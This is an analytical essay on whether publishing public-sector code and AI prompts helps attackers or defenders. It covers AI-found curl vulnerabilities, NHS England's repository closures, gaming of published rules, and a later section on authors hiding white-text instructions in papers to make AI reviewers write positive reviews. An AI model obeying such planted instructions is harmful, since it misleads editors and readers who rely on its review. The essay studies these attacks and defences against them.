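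At 15%, the formula gives 10 to 80 hours per real vulnerability, but the workload still grew because reports were arriving twice as often as in 2025. By late May, curl was getting more than one a day and had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that he was working more than ever, that his wife had become worried and that he might soon have to cut his hours. Good reports are in some ways harder to cope with than bad ones because a conscientious maintainer can't ignore them.

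Besides these reports from strangers, several companies have scanned curl with AI and given the team the results. Stenberg described the outcomes on his blog and in weekly emails, including Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

| Scan | What it reported | What curl's team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, 2025 | 809 possible problems | About 15% were real, and the team fixed them |
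| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 minor vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 problems | 1 confirmed vulnerability about a week later |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | 45 problems | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that weren't bugs, 1 completely wrong |

The Mythos scan also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Together, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year, in a program that people had already tested and reviewed for decades. The tools were much better at finding problems than at judging how much they mattered. The completely wrong finding in the last scan had the facts backwards, and Stenberg (2026) explains that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it reported. A team that applied AI suggestions without understanding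 them could therefore have made curl less safe.

A benefits office that published the code and prompts for its letter sorter probably wouldn't receive a report every day, since few security researchers would care about it. But it could get a burst of AI-generated reports after a critical news story, and unlike curl, whose security team has decades of experience, it might have nobody who could tell the good reports from the bad.

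### Could the owner do this in private?

The office doesn't need the public to find faults that an agent can see in the files. Before the system processes any claimant's letter, the office could run GPT-5.5 on its code, prompt and policy a hundred times. This would cost about $130 at the *ReproRepo* price, though checking the results would cost far more.

Private reviews have worked elsewhere. The STAI-X audits took place in repositories that only the authors and reviewers could see. The companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos on their own software as well as on open-source code. Curl's code is public, but the companies that scanned it worked with Stenberg's team rather than simply publishing what they found.

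The owner also has material that it can't publish, and this material may help people find errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper that an AI system had produced and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had an AI auditor and the full records of the research, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI auditor from the effect of the records.

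Another test by Queen and colleagues suggests that an AI auditor relies heavily on a project's records. They altered 25 of 50 claims from a project to make the results look better and asked the auditor to find the altered ones. It scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the list of claims, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false accusations. These were records of scientific research, not of a government service, but a letter sorter presents the same difficulty. Its records would contain the letters themselves, the exact text the model received and the labels it returned. An agent outside the office would have only the code, while an agent inside could compare the records and might notice that the model never received an eleventh page.

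However, running more reviews may add less than it seems. Suppose that one run has a 25.4% chance of identifying a particular fault. If five runs were independent, the chance that at least one would find it is:

1 − (1 − 0.254)⁵ ≈ 77%

If the model has a blind spot for that fault, the chance of finding it could stay close to zero after any number of runs. Outsiders who use the same model will tend to miss the same faults. Stenberg has noticed that curl now often gets detailed duplicate reports. So once an office has done a thorough AI review, outsiders who repeat it with the same tools will add little. A welfare adviser who tells an agent to look for ways the prompt could cause people with poor English to be treated badly might add much more.

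The owner also decides what the reviewer looks for, and that can hide errors. Dong and colleagues repeated their audits with blank checklists to see what difference the authors' answers made. For one table, the authors had said to assemble the figures from saved results. All three agents that had this instruction followed it and looked no further. One agent without the instruction traced the data back to its source and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's. The authors probably meant only to save time. At the VA, the people who corrected the contract script wanted more cancellations, and an agent with the same instructions would have helped them find more contracts to cancel.

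Private review also leaves the owner free to do nothing about the faults it finds. Researchers who submitted papers to STAI-X repaired their code because the conference would otherwise have kept their papers out of the proceedings. Swiss Post knew about a critical flaw in its voting system for two years and had it fixed properly only after outsiders published it. If an excellent AI review gave a benefits office a list of twenty faults a week before launch, the office could still decide to deal with them later. Nobody outside would know about the list unless the office had to show it to an auditor or publish it.

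## Does publishing code and prompts help attackers?

Publishing a benefits office's code and prompts would make it harder for the office to put off fixing faults it had found in private, but it would also show those faults to anyone who wanted to exploit them. Officials often give this risk as a reason for refusing to publish, as Spanish officials did with BOSCO's source code.

The usual answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how their system works, so that only the key has to stay secret. In the letter sorter, passwords serve as the key. If one leaks, the office can replace it within minutes, but replacing a program that was safe only because nobody had read it might take months.

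In Anderson's example, banks protected cash machine PINs for about two decades with special processors that hardly anyone outside the payment industry studied. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that attackers know how a system works. Most programs contain mistakes that nobody prepared for, however, so his advice doesn't prove that publication is harmless. Opponents of open source argue that attackers get the same chance to study the code as everyone else.

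### Why openness can help both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that the two effects cancel out under standard assumptions. He started from a known pattern in software testing, in which flaws become harder to find roughly in proportion to the time already spent looking. Suppose that after 10,000 hours of testing and fixing, the next flaw takes about 10,000 more hours to find.

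Now suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw five times harder to find. Testers who work for 10,000 hours without the code find only what they could have found in 2,000 hours with it, so they miss some fairly easy flaws. An attacker with the code would find one of those in about 2,000 hours, but the attacker doesn't have it either, so the search again takes about 10,000 hours.

| 10,000 hours of testing | Attack | Hours until the attacker finds a flaw |
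|---|---|---|
| With the code | With the code | 10,000 |
| Without the code | Without the code | 10,000 |
| With the code | Without the code | 50,000 |
| Without the code | With the code | 2,000 |

Anderson's result concerns the first two rows. An owner who keeps code secret hopes for the third, in which staff test with the code and attackers don't have it. Anderson replies that outside testing of a big commercial product soon outweighs the staff's earlier testing, but the letter sorter has no outside testers. In his model, secrecy would therefore protect it fairly well, provided that the staff do test it.

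The last row shows the danger of suddenly publishing the code of an old program that people have tested only from outside. The program will be easy to attack until its owner has dealt with a burst of newly visible flaws. An office can avoid much of this danger by publishing before launch, as Swiss Post did with its new voting system.

### A race to find the flaw

The same balance appears when defenders and attackers are looking for one particular flaw. Suppose that the letter sorter has a vulnerability that defenders (the staff and anyone else who would report it) find at a rate of 0.05 a month. Attackers find it at 0.02. These numbers are invented. If both sides search independently, the chance that defenders find it first is:

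0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) = 71%

If publication triples both rates, the chance stays the same:

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.06) = 71%

However, the average wait until somebody finds the flaw falls from 14.3 months to 4.8. How fast the office repairs it then matters more, because attackers keep searching while the staff work on the fix. If the repair takes two months, attackers who arrive second have a 4% chance of finding the flaw in that time when the code is private, and an 11% chance when it is public. Adding the cases in which attackers come first gives the overall risk:

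| Time needed for a repair | Attackers find the flaw before the fix: private code | Attackers find the flaw before the fix: public code |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 29% | 31% |
| Two months | 31% | 37% |
| Six months | 37% | 50% |

An office that repairs flaws within two weeks loses very little protection by publishing, while one that takes half a year loses a lot. Secrecy also helps protect short-lived tools. After two years, there is a 19% chance that neither side has found the flaw in the private code, compared with less than 1% for the public code. If the office retires the tool at that point, nobody may ever exploit the flaw.

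On the other hand, publication shortens the time attackers can quietly exploit a flaw they find first. Defenders take another 20 months on average to notice such a flaw in private code, compared with 6.7 months in public code.

This assumes that publication helps attackers and defenders by the same factor. If attackers read the code and no new defenders do, the defenders' chance of finding a fault first drops from 71% to 45%. If new defenders read it and attackers don't, the chance rises to 88%. People who would report a fault often don't read public code, so an office that publishes its code without arranging for anyone to review it risks lowering the defenders' chance to 45%.

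### What upsets the balance

Anderson wanted people to look for the conditions that favor attackers or defenders in real systems, which he never claimed were evenly matched. One condition favors attackers because they need only a single flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. He imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who worked for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, but there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw would be among them.

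Publishing code helps attackers of something as large as an operating system. A letter sorter may have only a few thousand lines of its own code, so a careful review could remove most of the serious flaws in that code. Whether the office publishes it has little effect on the number of flaws in the large programs the sorter depends on, such as the software that turns scans into text.

Source code also lets attackers see what has changed recently, and experienced testers expect to find most bugs in recent changes. Defenders can use the same information, but many owners are slow to act on it. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame.

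The security researcher Eric Rescorla took the pessimistic view further, arguing that if a program has so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one, repairing one hardly makes the program safer, while announcing it shows attackers how to break into every copy that hasn't been updated. But Schryen notes that Andy Ozment studied OpenBSD and found that different people do tend to discover the same vulnerabilities. Heartbleed, which two teams found within days of each other, fits Ozment's view, as do the duplicate reports curl now gets. When attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon, repairing it is clearly worthwhile.

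### Attacks on open and closed software

Evidence from real attacks gives some support to the worry that openness helps attackers. Ransbotham's *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* compared attempts to exploit vulnerabilities in open and closed software. It used two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, and HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010) puts the number of alerts at about 400 million. According to Ransbotham's conclusions, as quoted by LinuxInsider, vulnerabilities in open-source software were more likely to be exploited and drew more attempts, and the attacks spread sooner and reached more targets.

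An alert records an attempt, which may fail. The study also covers only known vulnerabilities, so it can't show which kind of software has fewer of them to begin with. Ransbotham thought that readers might remove many flaws from open code before its release. His data are more than 15 years old. Still, they fit the race calculation, since publication speeds up attackers and harms whoever is slow to install a fix.

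Open projects can also give attackers advance notice of vulnerabilities. When a programmer adds a fix to a public project, anyone can see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them, but most users have to wait for the next release to get the fix. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. It found that attackers often had a head start of weeks to months before the flaw was announced and users received the fix. It also found that 7% of the fixes were incomplete and nearly 5% damaged the software in some other way.

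Li and Paxson studied only open-source software, so they couldn't say whether owners of closed software do better. Their finding is less worrying for a government service that runs in one place, because the benefits office could install a repair on its own computers an hour before adding it to the public code.

### When word gets out before the fix

In 2005, Anderson noted that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches available. The attackers relied on owners who hadn't installed the patches. News of a flaw is even more useful to an attacker if it gets out before a patch exists.

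Suppose that researchers report a serious flaw in a widely used open-source program and the news leaks before a fix is ready. Attackers could already read the code, but now they know it contains a flaw worth finding. If this raises their rate in the race calculation from 0.02 a month to 2, their chance of finding the flaw within a week rises from about 0.5% to more than a third. For a known flaw, keeping the report secret until the fix is ready may therefore protect users far more than hiding the whole program would. This secrecy also ends on a definite date, unlike a decision to keep the code private.

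The letter sorter would be easier to protect than a program that runs on thousands of websites, where each owner has to install the fix. The benefits office would have one system to repair, and could switch it off for a day and sort letters by hand.

### NHS England closes its code

The UK government has been in an open disagreement about these risks for much of 2026. NHS England, which leads England's public health service, had for years published code on GitHub so that others could reuse it. Its commitment to doing so seems to have weakened before the latest AI models appeared. In December 2025, Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* reported that NHS England had removed its open source policy from its websites without an announcement. A spokesperson called this a regular clean-up.

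The immediate trigger was a warning from the Software Stewardship Lab, a nonprofit that looks for threats to open-source software. The lab had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of old flaws. HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* describes the vulnerabilities the lab found in commonly used software as "pretty severe". The lab's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, alerted NHS England and told HSJ that the flaws weren't unique to the NHS but could seriously affect services the public uses.

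On April 29, NHS England told its staff to make all code repositories (online project folders) private by default by May 11. Teams had until May 6 to request an exemption, and the organization's Engineering Board had to agree that the need was "explicit and exceptional". Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the reasoning, which was that public repositories could reveal design decisions and configuration details, and that models like Mythos could now draw conclusions from large amounts of code. A spokesperson described the restriction as temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of new AI models.

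Saif Abed, who advises health organizations on cybersecurity, called it "a sensible temporary step". He also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

Most of the public reaction was hostile, and a petition against the order gathered more than 2,000 signatures. Harbuz, whose warning had led to the order, said that restricting access "will not improve security". The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code, pointed out that attackers could still study the running systems. Its *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) adds that closing a repository doesn't remove existing copies. Terence Eden, who used to lead open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, suspected that a small group had overreacted to a report of some vulnerabilities. His *GDS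 weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (2026) mentions that a friend had already archived all of the NHS's repositories.

The copies weaken the case for closure, but not completely. They show the code as it was in May, so they become less useful to attackers as NHS programmers change it. Attackers can't search the new code, where many of the new bugs will be, but they can still find unrepaired old flaws in the copies. Closure would also do little about flaws in shared open-source components, which other people publish, except make it harder to see which components the NHS uses.

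### The government's answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the UK's online public services, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* on May 14, three days after the deadline. GDS rejected the main argument for the order, without naming NHS England, and told public bodies to stay open by default.

GDS accepted that public code can help attackers work faster and that AI may increase this advantage. It called the advantage "usually incremental" because attackers can find weaknesses by probing a running service, and because the danger depends mostly on how many weaknesses exist and how fast the owner fixes them. It also warned that staff may feel less urgency about fixing weaknesses once code is private, and that code gets harder to reopen the longer it stays private.

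Under the guidance, a team that wants to keep some code closed has to explain in a short threat model who the attacker is, what the attacker would learn from publication, and how that could realistically lead to harm. Exceptions should be narrow, have an end date and be reapproved periodically. Spain's Tribunal Supremo had asked for much the same thing in the BOSCO case.

GDS also listed what a team needs before it publishes, most importantly a named owner, a monitored address for security reports, agreed deadlines for serious repairs, and automatic checks for passwords left in the files. GDS expects a team that can't manage this to fix the service or shut it down rather than hide the code. In the race calculation, meeting these requirements moves an office from the six-month row of the table toward the two-week row, which helps whether or not the code is public.

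Both sides were estimating the size of an effect that neither had measured. The guidance rests mainly on reasoning and "user research". It doesn't compare attacks on open and closed public services, or count the faults that outsiders have reported in government code. NHS England's order, as Digital Health News quotes it, doesn't mention any attack that began with someone reading the public repositories.

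### What has happened since May

NHS England doesn't appear to have changed course. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that the first counts of closed repositories varied widely, from nearly 200 to more than 850 by May 17. Kimmich and John wrote in September that the order had no published threat model behind it. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported on November 23 that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organizations since the start of September. That brought the total since May to roughly a third of everything those organizations had published. Näder works for the FSFE, and his figures come from a list of repositories no longer at their old public addresses. Some may have moved, or their owners may have deleted them as obsolete.

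The missing material includes code for vaccination and screening services, and code that analysts use to produce health statistics. An attacker would gain little from most statistical code, but a reader might find a wrong formula in it, as happened with Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. If each repository had been given its own threat model, much of this code would probably have stayed public. In *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, List (2026) looked through a volunteer's archive of repositories withdrawn across the whole government and found mostly website code, data analysis and odds and ends.

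Other departments have continued to publish. In September, the housing ministry opened the code of its data system for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that finds hosts for refugees. Stevens (2026) mentions in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* that some code may still have to stay private for security reasons. GDS has no reliable way to make NHS England keep publishing. Kimmich and John write that GDS standards apply across government but are enforced inconsistently.

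The case for a temporary closure has also become harder to defend. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the best models anyone can download were four to five months behind the leading closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Kimmich and John conclude that a closure based on what one restricted model can do will soon be out of date. The same figures could also support caution, because more attackers will soon have a capable model to use on public code. But a few months of secrecy would help only if NHS England used the time to repair its systems, and it hasn't said how far those repairs have gone.

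### Are prompts different?

System prompts are harder to keep secret than code when the public can talk to the model. Grok displayed its instructions to users who asked, and people have collected what appear to be the prompts of most major chatbots. A company that relies on keeping its prompt secret is taking a considerable risk.

A back-office tool's prompt can stay private for longer. Someone who writes to a benefits office never sees the model's output, so they can't easily use their letter to extract its instructions. Such files can still leak in other ways, as the VA script did.

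For the same reason, publishing a back-office prompt would help an attacker more than publishing a chatbot's would. With the prompt, the code and the exact model version, anyone could run a copy of the letter sorter and test as many invented letters as they liked without the office seeing them. Without that material, an attacker would have to send real letters and guess what happened to them. Anderson's symmetry applies here too, because a welfare adviser could use the same kind of copy to check how the tool treats people with poor English.

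Bugs in code are usually easier to fix than weaknesses in how a model responds to text. Suppose an office uses an AI program to process letters. If a letter can trick the program through a bug in the code, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and test the result. If the text of a letter can mislead the model, the office can reword the prompt, but it can't be sure that a different letter won't have the same effect. Even if defenders discover the weakness first, they may have no complete fix, so attackers can keep trying to exploit it.

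Hiding the prompt doesn't remove that weakness either. The better protection is to limit what a misled model can do. If the letter sorter can only choose one of nine labels and flag a letter for staff to read, an attacker who knows the whole prompt might get a letter sent to the wrong team. If the model could also open other people's records or change payments, a single successful attack could do serious harm, and a secret prompt would be a poor safeguard. An office that thinks publishing its prompt would be unsafe should probably look first at what it has allowed the model to do.

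### Which details to withhold

GDS wrote its guidance for code, but most of its list of sensitive details works for prompts as well. For the letter sorter, the office could divide its material like this:

| Material | Publish it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, definitions and labels | Yes | Readers need them to find vague or mistaken rules |
| Exact model version | Usually | Outsiders can't reproduce a fault without it, though it also helps an attacker build a copy |
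| Passwords and access keys | Never | They belong in separate secure storage, and never in a prompt, which the model might repeat |
| Internal network addresses and administrators' pages | No | They help someone break in and have no bearing on how the tool treats a letter |
| Limits that trigger a security alarm | No | An attacker could stay just below them |
| Real letters | No | They contain private information; invented ones can show how the tool works |
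| Reports of serious flaws | After the repair | A rumor alone can speed up attackers |

"Security" can easily become an excuse to withhold more than this. The score at which a letter counts as urgent is a threshold, but it determines who gets help quickly, so it isn't a security control in GDS's sense. Withholding it would need a separate reason. The office should also mark each removal from the published prompt and state what kind of detail it removed. Grok's published prompts had no such marks, so readers couldn't tell that the passage xAI later blamed was missing.

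## Do people game a system once its rules are public?

Officials may want to withhold the score at which a letter counts as urgent, even though knowing it won't help anyone break into the benefits office's computers, because people who know what the tool looks for may write whatever gets their letter to the front of the queue. This is gaming, which means changing one's behavior or data to get a better result from a decision rule without changing what the rule is supposed to measure.

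*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the example of a health score based on food purchases and step counts from a Fitbit wristband. People who raise their score by exercising and eating well aren't gaming it, because they also become healthier. People game the score when they buy carrots without eating them and put the Fitbit on the dog. Breaking into the company's database to change the step count would be an attack rather than gaming.

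Publishing a rule can encourage honest changes as well as gaming. Suppose the letter sorter's prompt treats a letter as urgent if the writer faces eviction within 14 days. Once the rule is public, some tenants who would have left out the date will include it, and the tool will work better. Others will make up a date. If the office hides the rule to prevent false dates, it will also receive fewer true ones.

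### The cost of faking a score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model of gaming. The owner of a system publishes a rule, and people then decide whether to spend money or effort to look better than they are. For example, a school might favor children with many books at home because such children tend to do well in class. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody reads.

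To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a training program wants people with a true score of at least 50. It publishes its rule and accepts anyone who appears to have 50 points. A place is worth 10 to each applicant, and each faked point costs 2. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if:

2 × points faked < 10

Applicants will fake up to just under five points, so with the bar at 50, everyone above 45 gets in. Someone at exactly 45 would gain nothing overall by faking, and the model assumes that they don't. If the program raises the bar to 55, only applicants above 50 will get in.

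| True score | Bar at 50 | Bar at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Would have to pay 12; stays out | Would have to pay 22; stays out |
| 46 | Pays 8 and gets in | Would have to pay 18; stays out |
| 52 | Gets in for free | Pays 6 and gets in |
| 56 | Gets in for free | Gets in for free |

The higher bar restores almost exactly the selection that the program wanted, but people who honestly qualify now have to fake points to get in. Someone with 52 points, for example, has to fake three. If 100 applicants have scores spread evenly between 50 and 55, they will pay about 500 in total for places they should have received for free.

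The higher bar also stops working well if faking costs some people more than others. An applicant who pays 1 per point can get in with a true score of 46 by faking nine points. An applicant with a true score of 52 needs to fake only three, but at 4 per point that is too expensive, so the program rejects them. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to have the advantage in general, because they have more resources for learning complicated rules. Some people also refuse to lie, even if that means being rejected.

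Real rules often have many inputs, which makes it harder to correct for gaming. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly ideal rule when the effort needed to fake inputs has a simple structure, but proved that the general problem is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. No method can always find even such a rule in a reasonable time, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

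*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses a mathematical model to show that a firm can benefit from making its algorithm transparent under a broad set of conditions, even though users respond to it. This could happen, for example, if the people the algorithm is meant to select find its criteria easiest to meet, because applicants' effort would then give the firm useful information about them.

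### When disclosure gives people something to fake

Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that officials and companies exaggerate the danger of gaming. They point out that people can game a rule only if they can change something it uses and gain enough to justify the effort. An employer whose software prefers tall applicants for stocking shelves could disclose that preference without making it easier to game, because applicants can't make themselves taller. Short applicants could then challenge the rule on the grounds that they are better at stocking the lower shelves.

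A rule with many inputs may also be harder to game than it looks. Changing one input may be easy, but a complex model's output might change only when several inputs change together, and people may not know which ones. Complexity protects the model less if people can run a copy and try different answers.

It also matters whether an input causes the outcome the owner cares about. Borrowers who learn that lenders value prompt payment may start paying their debts on time, which probably makes them better borrowers. If a lender instead rewarded borrowers for sending text messages, they could send more without becoming more likely to repay.

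People can often work out a rule that nobody has published. One set of US police guidelines, described by Bambauer and Zarsky, told officers that a car with a single key on the keychain, fast-food bags and an air freshener might be carrying drugs. Smugglers who knew this could add keys and throw away the bags. Police have to explain most stops and searches, so people would learn the rule as police used it. Big smuggling operations would learn it before innocent drivers because they have more experience of being stopped. Keeping a rule secret can therefore give an advantage to the people it is most meant to catch.

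Cofone and Strandburg think that owners should generally disclose what an algorithm predicts, because the people it scores can't change what the owner chose to predict. By that reasoning, the US health systems that used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help could safely have disclosed that it predicted the cost of care.

Some attempts to fool a rule may even correct its mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg mention job applicants who change their names to avoid a racial bias that software learned from past hiring. Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems*, defending gaming in welfare, health and insurance as a legitimate way to contest a system. Gaming may be fair to someone a rule has misjudged, but when a program has a fixed budget, a person who games it may take the place of someone in greater need.

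For the letter sorter, gaming is a weak reason to hide the urgency threshold. A claimant who learns that the threshold is 0.7 still doesn't know what score a particular sentence will get. Someone who ran a copy of the tool could find out, but would only get a member of staff to read their letter sooner. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a welfare-fraud model like Rotterdam's, since someone who gamed it might avoid an investigation.

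### Three million changed scores in Colombia

The clearest before-and-after evidence on disclosure comes from Colombia, where local officials seem to have done much of the gaming. Starting in 1994, municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighborhoods and scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, local officials received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

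In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people. Until 1997, there was no clear jump in the number of families at the eligibility cutoff. From 1998, far more families scored just below it than just above, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, which gave people no reason to look poor, showed no such jump in 1997 or 2003, so a recession or a real change in poverty is unlikely to explain the pattern.

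Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that three million people had false scores, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The financial impact was about 7% of the health and social security budget. One municipality recorded interviews with around 45,000 people in one day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker had handled all of them, so the applicants probably didn't arrange this themselves. The jump at the cutoff was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading benefits for votes.

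The Colombian case is weak evidence against public access, though it shows how much damage people can do when they know the formula and control the data. The government had given the formula to those people, so hiding it from everyone else would not have stopped them. Municipalities with more newspaper readers and community organizations had smaller jumps, so public scrutiny may have discouraged some cheating, but the differences were small and could have other causes.

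The formula also helped Camacho and Conover find the cheating. They recalculated scores from the recorded answers and found four municipalities with whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. Someone with only the final scores might have noticed the jump at 47, but could not have made this check.

The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found that people manipulated that version too. Colombia has since begun checking what people report against 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. These checks don't depend on keeping the formula secret, but an error in one of the databases could cause an honest family to lose its benefits.

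### Paying people to fool an app

In Colombia, behavior changed after the release of a formula, but nobody had randomly assigned who would receive it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran an experiment in Kenya that varied how much people knew about a rule. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some lenders do when deciding on small loans. The app offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

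Disclosing the details of an ordinary rule reduced its performance by 23%, compared with 9.3% for a rule designed to account for gaming. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with plausible ranges of about 11–35% for the ordinary rule and 1–18% for the other.

To design the second kind of rule, the researchers first paid people to change particular habits and measured how much they did so. They assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square, which gives a simple formula for one habit:

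extra activity = reward per unit / difficulty of changing it

Suppose a rule pays 10 for each text message sent and 10 for each call received. If the difficulty is 2 for messages and 20 for calls, a person will send five extra messages but arrange only half an extra call on average. A rule that accounts for gaming gives less weight to the messages. In the experiment, people found outgoing messages and calls easier to change than incoming ones.

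People in the experiment were paid to fool the app and weren't punished for trying, so the results may overstate how much people would game a rule when lying carries a penalty. They may also understate gaming by loan applicants, who have longer to learn the rule and may have more to gain. Still, the results show that publishing a rule can make it less accurate, and that a better rule can prevent much of the loss.

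Asking a question can also reveal part of a rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census asked some people whether they owned a flat-screen television. Being asked caused them to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently because they wanted to look poorer. An office that collects data through a form can't hide the questions from the people who fill it in.

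### Instructions that only the AI sees

In 2025 some researchers tried to influence AI reviewers whose prompts they had never seen. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv with instructions in white or tiny text, which human readers would not notice but a language model would process with the rest of the paper. This is both gaming and an attack, because the author wants a better review and exploits a vulnerability in the model to get it.

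*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten only demanded a positive review, and seven of those used identical wording, so authors had probably copied it from each other. Three others gave the model a detailed plan, which included mentioning only minor, easily fixed weaknesses. Lin searched for a few known phrases and could have missed other wording. Authors could also have hidden instructions in the version they sent to a conference and removed them before posting the paper.

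Some authors said they were trying to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something that didn't help the author, such as a review of a different paper.

None of these authors needed to see a reviewer's prompt, since a general order to be positive might work on any model. Lin cites research in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, though, hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism. If a reviewing prompt were published, an author could therefore judge whether a general order was likely to work and test better wording on a copy of the prompt. Publication would also let other people see that the prompt was weak and suggest a stronger one.

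Lin mentions that job applicants have used white text in the same way to fool résumé-screening software. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the trick in papers "an obvious extension" of this practice. Neither says how many applicants do it or how often it works. Applicants can also openly tailor their résumés to the software by repeating terms from the job advertisement. That is gaming if they don't have the skills they list, but if they do, it may only help the software detect those skills.

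Journals and employers can look for hidden text without keeping their prompts secret. Lin suggests comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software can read from an image of the page, and treating words that appear only in the file as suspicious. The letter sorter already works from scanned images, so white text on white paper would never reach its model. A visible instruction could still reach it, but a staff member who opened the letter could see the instruction too.

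### Withholding only part of a rule

An owner who has good reason to expect gaming can still publish a good deal. Each way of limiting disclosure hides different errors:

| Approach | What outsiders can still examine | Errors they could no longer find |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the logic but not the cutoffs or weights | Inputs, definitions and what the system predicts | A wrong cutoff, a badly chosen weight or a mistake in calculating someone's score |
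| Publish everything and check people at random | The whole rule | None in the rule itself, but possibly unfairness in who gets checked |
| Publish after a delay | Old versions | Any error that is only in the current version |
| Give vetted access | Everything, but only for a few people | Errors that those few don't have the knowledge to recognize |

Withholding a cutoff discourages faking by making its benefit uncertain. In the training program, suppose an applicant with 46 points thinks the bar is equally likely to be 50 or 55. Faking four points costs 8 and gives them half a chance of a place worth 10, an expected gain of only 5. The applicant therefore doesn't fake, even if the real bar is 50. But some applicants still fake points they may not need. Someone with 53 points will fake two more, because that costs 4 and adds half a chance of a place, worth 5. The protection also weakens as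 applicants compare results, and Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions.

Hiding the weights might protect a rule better than hiding the cutoff, since the jump in Colombia appeared only after officials got the formula. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus already disclose the factors they use but not their exact weights. But outsiders who saw only the factors would miss an error like Facebook's decision to count an emoji reaction as five likes.

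With random checks, the owner can publish the whole rule and make faking riskier. Suppose that the training program checks one successful applicant in ten, and that anyone caught faking loses the place and pays a fine of 50. The expected gain from faking is then:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 2 × points faked = 4 − 2 × points faked

Faking is now worthwhile only for people who need fewer than two points, so everyone above 48 gets in, instead of everyone above 45. A fine of 90 would remove the gain completely but would be very harsh on someone who made an honest mistake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this risk of an audit as what the standard model lacks.

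Checks work only for facts that somebody can verify. The benefits office could ask for an eviction notice, but it can't easily check how desperate a person feels. The checkers also need to be independent of anyone who benefits from false answers. In Colombia, local officials benefited from them. The cases to check have to be chosen at random, too. The US tax authority uses a secret formula to help choose which returns to audit, so outsiders can't look for unfairness in it.

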